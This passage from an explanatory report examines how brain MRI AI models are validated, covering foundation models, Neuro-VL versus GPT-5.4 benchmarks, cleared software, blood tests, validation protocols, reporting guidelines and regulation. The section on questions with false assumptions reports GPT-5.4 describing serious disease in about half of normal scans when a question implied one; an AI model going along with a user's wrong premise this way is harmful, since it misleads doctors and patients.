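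Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, developed BrainIAC in a similar way with fewer scans. *BrainIAC model shows promise for broad brain MR analysis with limited data* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the team trained it on nearly 49,000 brain scans and evaluated it on seven tasks. These included estimating "brain age", dementia risk and survival with brain cancer, and identifying tumour mutations. None of these four involves naming the type of tumour, as the Kaggle classifiers do. Doctors normally identify mutations from tissue, so a reliable estimate from a scan could be useful before an operation.

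Mass General Brigham reports that BrainIAC outperformed more specialised models, especially when there was little training data. The comparison included two other pretrained models, MedicalNet and BrainSegFounder (Hall, 2026, *A Closer Look at the Potential of AI Foundation Models*). This is good evidence that pretraining on brain scans reduces the need for labelled data, but it does not establish that any of the seven predictions is accurate enough to guide treatment.

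The Michigan models are less useful for dementia so far. Alzheimer's disease is not one of Prima's 52 diagnoses, and radiologists' reports describe brain shrinkage but seldom establish whether a patient has the disease. Lyu and colleagues instead tested Prima's features on ADNI and OASIS, where the features matched or exceeded earlier networks in cross-validation. Both datasets consist of research volunteers, on whom dementia classifiers already did well before the Paris study.

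### General-purpose models

General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series can answer questions about images in ordinary language. In the 2025 comparison by Kondepudi and colleagues, three experts judged reports on 300 CT and MRI studies from two systems: NeuroVFM paired with a language model, and GPT-5. About 10 per cent of NeuroVFM's key findings were wrong, compared with about 20 per cent of GPT-5's. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

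In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a newer version, GPT-5.4, with Google's Gemma 4 and their own Neuro-VL, which combines an image network with a language model. They trained Neuro-VL on 911,506 MRI and CT studies, using hundreds of thousands of questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the radiologists' reports.

The test had 31,975 questions on scans from Michigan and from 24 public datasets. About half asked whether a head CT showed a particular abnormality, and most of the rest were multiple-choice. Across 17 combinations of task and dataset, Neuro-VL scored on average 15.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 and 16.9 higher than Gemma 4. On Michigan MRI scans, it chose the right diagnosis from six options in 81.1 per cent of questions, compared with 58.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 51.6 per cent for Gemma 4. Random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

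The public datasets are a better guide to performance at other hospitals, and Neuro-VL's lead was less consistent on them.

| Disease (public dataset) | Studies | Neuro-VL, correct diagnosis (per cent) | GPT-5.4, correct diagnosis (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma (BraTS-GLI) | 625 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| Meningioma (BraTS-MEN) | 500 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| Metastases (UCLUK-MRI-LONG) | 43 | 41.9 | 53.5 |
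| Acute stroke (JHU-ACUTE-STROKE) | 593 | 75.4 | 57.8 |
| Vestibular schwannoma, a tumour of the balance nerve (Vestibular-Schwannoma-MC-RC2) | 271 | 90.8 | 79.3 |
| Multiple sclerosis (two datasets combined) | 44 | 84.1 | 95.5 |

Both models missed about a third of the meningiomas, which classifiers trained on the Kaggle images rarely get wrong. The questions were also easier than they could have been, because the team kept only studies with larger-than-median lesions when a dataset included lesion outlines. BraTS scans have the skull removed, which may make meningiomas harder to recognise because they grow from the membranes just beneath it. Still, 64 per cent on large meningiomas is far below the 99 per cent on the benchmarks. None of the public MRI datasets with confirmed diagnoses covers dementia.

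Part of Neuro-VL's lead on the Michigan scans may come from the form of the questions, because GPT-5 models wrote both the training questions and the test questions for datasets with reports. Zhao and colleagues found that early versions were sensitive to the wording of the options, and changed the training to reduce this. Neuro-VL led GPT-5.4 by 23 points on the Michigan diagnoses, but by 7 on the glioma dataset, where the answers came from the dataset's own labels. The larger lead at Michigan could also come from training on Michigan's own scanners and reports.

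The results for GPT-5.4 are not an upper limit for general-purpose models. The team tested it at the medium reasoning setting and scored only its first response, and newer models have since appeared. The gap may have narrowed or closed.

#### When the question contains a mistake

A doctor who requests a scan usually names a suspected disease, and the suspicion is often wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a question contains a false assumption, using 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal and 246 MRI studies with a glioma or a stroke.

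| Test | Neuro-VL, correct (per cent) | GPT-5.4, correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral question | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease | 95.6 | 64.1 |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease and its location | 97.3 | 51.4 |
| Glioma or stroke, question names the right one | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| Glioma or stroke, question names the wrong one | 90.2 | 44.5 |

GPT-5.4 described serious disease in about half of the normal scans when the question implied that there was disease in a particular place. Its score of 99.6 per cent on abnormal scans with a correct hint is also suspect, because it also followed wrong hints. A benchmark that names the disease in the question could therefore make a model look almost perfect.

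The effect was smaller when the misleading information came as a patient's symptoms or history before a neutral question, which is closer to how doctors write requests. In this format, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing disease in 73 to 89 per cent of normal scans, and Neuro-VL in 94 to nearly 100 per cent. Neuro-VL had an advantage in all these tests because its training included examples of correcting false assumptions. The result shows that developers can train this ability, but is weaker evidence of how the model handles kinds of mistakes that its training did not cover.

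Neuro-VL can also compare two scans of the same patient, and it answered 87.5 per cent of questions about changes between them correctly, compared with 81.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. Its measurements were much less reliable, with estimates of tumour size wrong by an average of 7 to 9 millimetres in each direction. For a tumour 30 millimetres wide, that is an error of up to 30 per cent, which could hide real growth or suggest growth that had not happened.

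Zhao and colleagues list the retrospective design among their main limitations. They have begun studying how doctors work with Neuro-VL and plan a prospective study.

### What cleared software does

Most of the brain MRI software that regulators have cleared has narrower aims than diagnosis. The FDA has cleared several programs that measure brain volumes, including NeuroQuant, icobrain and Neuroreader. They outline the hippocampus and other structures, and usually compare each volume with that of healthy people of the same age. A doctor then has to interpret the results, such as a small hippocampus.

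*Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020) tested two programs, Neuroreader and volBrain, on routine scans of 239 patients with cognitive problems. Hippocampal volume alone gave a balanced accuracy of 46 to 71 per cent, depending on the comparison. Guessing between two diagnoses would give 50 per cent.

These patients came from a Paris memory clinic, and their diagnoses included frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia and depression as well as Alzheimer's disease. The memory-centre team reports that three neurologists agreed on each diagnosis, using spinal fluid tests as well as symptoms and scans. The labels were therefore much more reliable than the codes in the 39-hospital study, and the low accuracy is more likely due to several of these diseases shrinking the same brain structures than to labelling errors.

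Doctors still mostly judge brain shrinkage by eye. *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia*, a 2026 article, describes visual rating scales as effective and widely used, and automatic measurement as a complement to them.

Other cleared software sorts scans by urgency so that radiologists can read the most urgent ones first, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Most of these triage products for the head work on CT and flag suspected bleeding or a blocked artery.

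A third use is finding side effects of the new drugs lecanemab and donanemab, which remove amyloid from the brain and can cause swelling or small bleeds. According to *Ultra‐fast MRI for dementia diagnosis and treatment eligibility*, patients need an MRI before they can have these drugs, partly because MRI can detect swelling and bleeds. The FDA cleared icobrain aria in 2024 to help radiologists find them.

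In the software's main reader study, published by Sima and colleagues in JAMA Network Open in 2024, sixteen radiologists assessed scans from 199 patients with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 71 to 87 per cent for swelling and from 69 to 79 per cent for bleeds, while specificity stayed above 80 per cent. The study used stored scans, so it did not measure whether the software would have led doctors to pause treatment or reduced harm to patients.

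*Radiological classification of dementia from anatomical MRI assisted by machine learning-derived maps* tested whether maps produced by a classifier improve radiologists' diagnoses. It used scans from 146 patients (83 with Alzheimer's disease, 39 with frontotemporal dementia and 24 with depression). This design tests the radiologist and the software together, which is closer to practice than testing the software alone. However, every patient had one of these three established diagnoses, whereas a radiologist in a clinic doesn't start with a short list of possible diagnoses.

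### Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease

A blood test is now also an alternative to MRI classifiers for Alzheimer's disease. In May 2025 the FDA cleared Fujirebio's Lumipulse test for people aged 55 or over who have symptoms and are attending a specialist clinic. It measures the ratio of two proteins in the blood, p-tau217 (a form of tau) and amyloid-beta 1-42 (a form of amyloid).

The FDA based its decision on samples from 499 people with cognitive impairment. Of those who tested positive, 91.7 per cent had amyloid according to a PET scan or a spinal fluid test, and of those who tested negative, 97.3 per cent did not. Fewer than 20 per cent had an inconclusive result. In October 2025 the FDA also cleared Roche's Elecsys test for another form of tau, p-tau181, to help family doctors rule out Alzheimer's disease. In a study of 312 people, 97.9 per cent of negative results were correct.

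These figures are not directly comparable with a classifier's accuracy, because the blood tests predict whether a person has amyloid in the brain, while most MRI classifiers predict a clinical diagnosis. The shares of correct results also depend on how common amyloid was among the people tested. Still, the blood tests measure proteins involved in the disease, and the FDA's evidence came from people with symptoms. MRI shows shrinkage, which appears later and has many causes. The Paris study gives little reason to expect an MRI classifier to do better on ordinary patients.

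A classifier that only separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition therefore adds little to the blood test, except perhaps for people whose blood result is unclear. Its developers could measure the gain by comparing predictions from the blood test alone with predictions from the blood test and the scan together.

MRI can answer questions that the blood tests cannot. Someone can have amyloid in the brain even though most of their symptoms come from small strokes or a tumour, both of which a scan can show. MRI can also show the swelling and bleeding that the new drugs can cause.

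## What should a validation study contain, and what do regulators require?

Leakage, shortcuts, small samples and dataset shift each need a different test. A sound validation study includes these tests in a fixed order, with quick checks on the files before more demanding work with patients.

### A protocol for one brain tumour classifier

Suppose a team wants to sell software that sorts brain MRI scans into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour, and plans to build it from the Nickparvar collection. The team would work through ten steps.

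| Step | Failure it finds or prevents | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record where each image came from | Collections with a shared source | Copying that nobody documented |
| 2. Search for duplicates | Test images that are also in the training set | Different slices from one patient |
| 3. Split by patient | Scores raised by recognising patients | Hospitals and scanners on both sides of the split |
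| 4. Run a file-property baseline | A link between an image's source and its diagnosis | Clues to the source that exist only in the pixels |
| 5. Fix the model and thresholds on validation data | Settings tuned to the test set | Settings that suit only one hospital |
| 6. Test once | Overfitting to the training images | Any flaw shared by the training and test sets |
| 7. Test on screened external data | Dependence on the original hospitals | Problems at hospitals unlike the external ones |
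| 8. Report intervals, calibration and subgroups | Lucky scores, misleading probabilities, weak results in some groups | Wrong labels |
| 9. Test prospectively | Poor images and misuse by staff | Rare errors and slow changes |
| 10. Monitor after release | New scanners, different patients, faulty updates | Missed disease that nobody follows up |

The record of sources should give each image's collection, hospital, scanner, patient number and method of diagnosis. Nickparvar's description lists SARTAJ as a source, so SARTAJ cannot serve as an external test set. The description does not mention the Navoneel collection, which also overlaps with Nickparvar, so the team still has to compare the images.

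A duplicate search can fail without warning. Vangala and colleagues found that the Figshare files store each picture column by column. Software that reads them row by row swaps the picture's rows and columns and finds no matches, so the data appear to have no duplicates. To catch such faults, a team can plant resized, recompressed and mirrored copies and check that the search finds them. It should also run the search on images known to have no duplicates. Vangala and colleagues recommend reporting the results at several thresholds and publishing the exact list of files in each set.

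The Nickparvar collection first fails on the patient-level split. Vangala and colleagues could trace only 201 of its 1,600 test images to a Figshare patient, and nobody can check the rest. A team could use only the Figshare images, which have patient numbers, but a test set made up of a fifth of the 233 patients would contain only 47 people. A classifier that made no errors on 47 patients could still have a true error rate of about 6 per cent.

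Vangala and colleagues consider the file-property baseline their most important recommendation, because removing duplicates had not changed the scores. The Nickparvar collection fails this check. The baseline must be run on the original files, since re-saving every image in one size and format would remove most of the clues from the files but leave traces of the source in the pixels.

At this point the team should change its data, because a better network would not solve the problem. It should get scans, labelled with patient numbers, of people with and without tumours from the same hospitals and scanners, and repeat the first four steps on them.

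With suitable data, the team trains its networks and uses the validation set to choose the model, the thresholds and any correction to the probabilities. It then freezes these choices, along with the image preparation and the rule for unreadable scans, and records which result will be the main one. These steps would not have prevented the mistake in Asare's experiment, where the network with the best validation score did worst on external images. Using scans from a separate hospital for validation would reduce the risk of choosing such a network.

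The team runs the frozen model on the test set once and stores its raw scores for every image so that others can recalculate the results. If the team changes the model after seeing the test result, the test set has become a validation set, and the team needs a new test set.

The external set should consist of consecutive patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, including people with strokes, metastases and earlier brain surgery. Tissue diagnoses should determine the tumour type where they exist. The team should check this set for images and patients that also appear in the training data, then run the file-property baseline fitted to the training data on it. If the baseline does better than guessing, the same shortcut may work in both sets, and the external test cannot rule out that the model uses it.

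The report should give confidence intervals calculated by resampling patients, separate results for each scanner, age group and tumour type, and a measure of calibration. An average over several networks can hide poor calibration in one of them. In the experiments by Vangala and colleagues, the calibration error averaged across networks was 4.4 points on the Nickparvar test folder and 4.8 on external images, but the error of the small network built from scratch rose from 7.8 to 18.5.

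Validation studies also need to plan for subgroup comparisons. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200,000 screening visits to compare three ethnic groups. Few brain tumour studies could come near that number, so they should at least report a confidence interval for each group.

The prospective test can begin with the software running on new scans while doctors work as usual, without seeing its results. In a later stage, doctors see the results, and the team records whether they diagnose sooner, change their decisions or ignore the software. The IDx-DR trial was prospective but did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

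### Monitoring after release

The simplest way to monitor the software is to count the scans it flags. Suppose a hospital scans 400 people a month and the software usually flags 40 of them. Chance alone would mostly keep the monthly count between 28 and 52, so if a new scanner doubled it to 80, the change would be clear within a month.

The number of scans flagged each month would not reveal a loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 95 to 85 per cent, the software would flag two fewer scans a month, far less than the normal variation. To detect the loss, the hospital would have to compare the software's answers with the final diagnoses. Over a year with about 240 tumours, the software would miss about 36 instead of 12, which is an obvious difference.

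This comparison is easy when a radiologist reads every scan anyway. In retinal screening, software may clear people without a human check, so the programme has to pay graders to read a random sample of the cleared photographs. The hospital should also rerun a stored set of cases after each software update.

### What the guidelines cover

Researchers have written several guidelines for validation studies. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns that the guidelines have different purposes and are not interchangeable.

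| Guideline | Purpose |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting how a prediction model was developed or tested |
| CLAIM (2020, revised 2024) | Reporting studies of AI in medical imaging |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging whether a study's results are biased |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting the first use of a system with patients |
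| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting randomised trials |
| Metrics Reloaded (2024) | Choosing performance measures |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, with 52 parts, for researchers to report. These include how the test data differ from the development data, how the researchers chose the sample size and thresholds, and where others can find the protocol, data and code. Results should have confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

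Collins and colleagues point out that the checklist does not measure quality. A team could split slices at random, describe this openly and satisfy the item on dividing the data, even though the reported accuracy would be too high.

The revised CLAIM addresses this fault more directly. According to the list in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, researchers must report the level at which their data sets are separate, such as by image or by patient. Other items cover the choice of reference standard and how much the people labelling the images disagreed.

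STARD-AI extends an older checklist for all diagnostic tests. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items, mainly about the data, the evaluation of the AI test, and bias between groups of patients. Researchers also explain the test's intended use and how it fits into a clinic's existing work, as a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* shows.

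*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people who judge studies, such as reviewers or hospitals buying software. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Assessors use the answers to rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. One question is whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided leakage, so a random split by slice would count against the study. Another is whether people made the diagnoses without using the model's inputs. Alzheimer's classifiers that receive memory test scores would often fail that question.

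Reviewers can also use QUADAS-3 to assess diagnostic accuracy studies. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* recommends judging each relevant accuracy estimate separately, since one study may contain both a sound result and a biased one. The QUADAS-C extension covers comparisons, such as software against doctors.

According to *Black box no more*, DECIDE-AI is for the stage between tests on stored data and large clinical trials. It focuses mainly on safety and how people work with the system. CONSORT-AI, by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, so that researchers also report the skills staff needed, how unusable images were handled and what errors the system made.

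Metrics Reloaded, by Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, helps researchers choose performance measures based on features of their problem, such as how common each class is, how harmful each error would be and whether doctors will rely on the model's probabilities. For a tumour classifier, these measures would normally include sensitivity for each tumour type and calibration as well as overall accuracy.

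No guideline in the table makes a file-property baseline a standard item. Vangala and colleagues suggest adding one to CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI.

### Do researchers follow the guidelines?

*Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 studies from 2018 to 2021 against the CLAIM checklist. On average, the studies met 20 of the 42 items, and the best met 31. Reporting was weakest on how the researchers collected and managed the data, established the true diagnosis and validated the model. Many of these teams could not have used CLAIM, which was published in 2020, so the low scores are better evidence that a checklist was needed than that CLAIM failed.

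A study can score well on CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, and still be weak. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, reports average compliance of 73.3 per cent, but none of the studies had tested its model on external data.

Missing information also limits what reviewers can judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, does not apply the full PROBAST+AI because many of the studies did not describe their safeguards against leakage, their calibration or their thresholds. The ratings would mostly have measured poor reporting.

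A study's claim to have followed a guideline is weak evidence by itself. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma*, an external validation study of brain tumours, states that its team followed STARD-AI after consulting a guideline library in January 2022. The final checklist came out on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, so the team must have worked from an earlier description.

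It is still uncertain whether checklists have improved practice. Young and colleagues found less leakage in recent Alzheimer's studies, but checklists may not be the reason. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the length of STARD-AI may put people off and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system that should make it easier to compare reporting across fields.

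### Rules in the United States

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category called retinal diagnostic software devices, with its own rules (21 CFR 886.1100). Later products can obtain clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The rules set no minimum accuracy, but a company must measure sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and of negative results that are correct, under the conditions in which clinics will use the product. It must give confidence intervals, and it may not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason. It must also measure how much results vary between users and cameras, provide a training programme for users, and test whether it works. The labelling must summarise the results and describe the patients in the study.

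These requirements cover several weaknesses in the brain tumour literature, such as treating slices as separate cases, but they do not make companies compare their products with rivals on the same patients.

Companies may want to retrain a model after clearance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For this to work, the test data must stay separate from the training data through every update.

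The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for cleared devices, but these have often left out basic facts. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the company had reported only retrospective studies. The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300 cases. Only 17 summaries showed that the company had considered results for different groups of patients. The retinal systems had prospective trials, so they were better documented than most.

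### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis is normally at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong result could cause serious harm. A brain tumour classifier would therefore probably be in a higher class than the retinal systems in the London study, which had or were seeking class IIa certificates.

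An independent organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before a product in class IIa or above can carry the CE mark. The manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. It must publish a summary of that evidence only for class III and implanted devices, so a hospital may find little public information about a class IIa retinal system.

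Some products still have certificates under older rules. The European Commission says their transition periods end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on risk class and other conditions. A CE mark alone therefore does not show which rules a product has met.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, allow human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028.

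Systems already on sale by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect state-run screening programmes.

Manufacturers had complained of having to satisfy two sets of rules, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act with fewer direct duties, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July 2026 regulation moved machinery but not medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the devices remain subject to both laws. The Commission can still limit overlapping duties, and *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of the legal texts, gives 2 August 2027 as its deadline for doing so. Until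 then, manufacturers cannot know exactly which duties they will have.

### Objections and replies

Prospective studies and careful expert grading are expensive, and small research groups may not be able to afford them. The checks that expose the worst problems in the brain tumour collections are cheap because they need only the image files. Running them first can avoid paying for a clinical study of a model that has learned the wrong thing. For later stages, several companies can share one evaluation, as eight did in London.

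**Data access.** Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending scans to outsiders. In London, Rudnicka and colleagues instead had companies send in their software, which they ran on a secure server after removing personal details and file metadata from the photographs. Companies had 15 months to submit their systems, but most did not take part. Companies' unwillingness to take part can therefore be as great an obstacle as privacy.

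**Local testing.** Some researchers argue that testing a system at the hospital that will use it matters more than external validation elsewhere. Collins and colleagues partly support this argument, writing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Moons and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a model more than once. In the London results, the false positive rate of a single system differed by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients, so one overall figure is not enough.

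But most local tests are too small to replace a large external one. Suppose a clinic tests a system on 50 people with referable retinopathy, expects 90 per cent sensitivity, and decides to reject the system if it misses ten or more. A system with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent would fail this test only 2 per cent of the time. If its sensitivity had fallen to 70 per cent, it would fail 96 per cent of the time, but at 85 per cent it would fail only 21 per cent of the time, so the clinic would usually miss a moderate decline. Large external studies are better for choosing between systems, and a local test can then check that the chosen one works with the clinic's own cameras, staff and patients.
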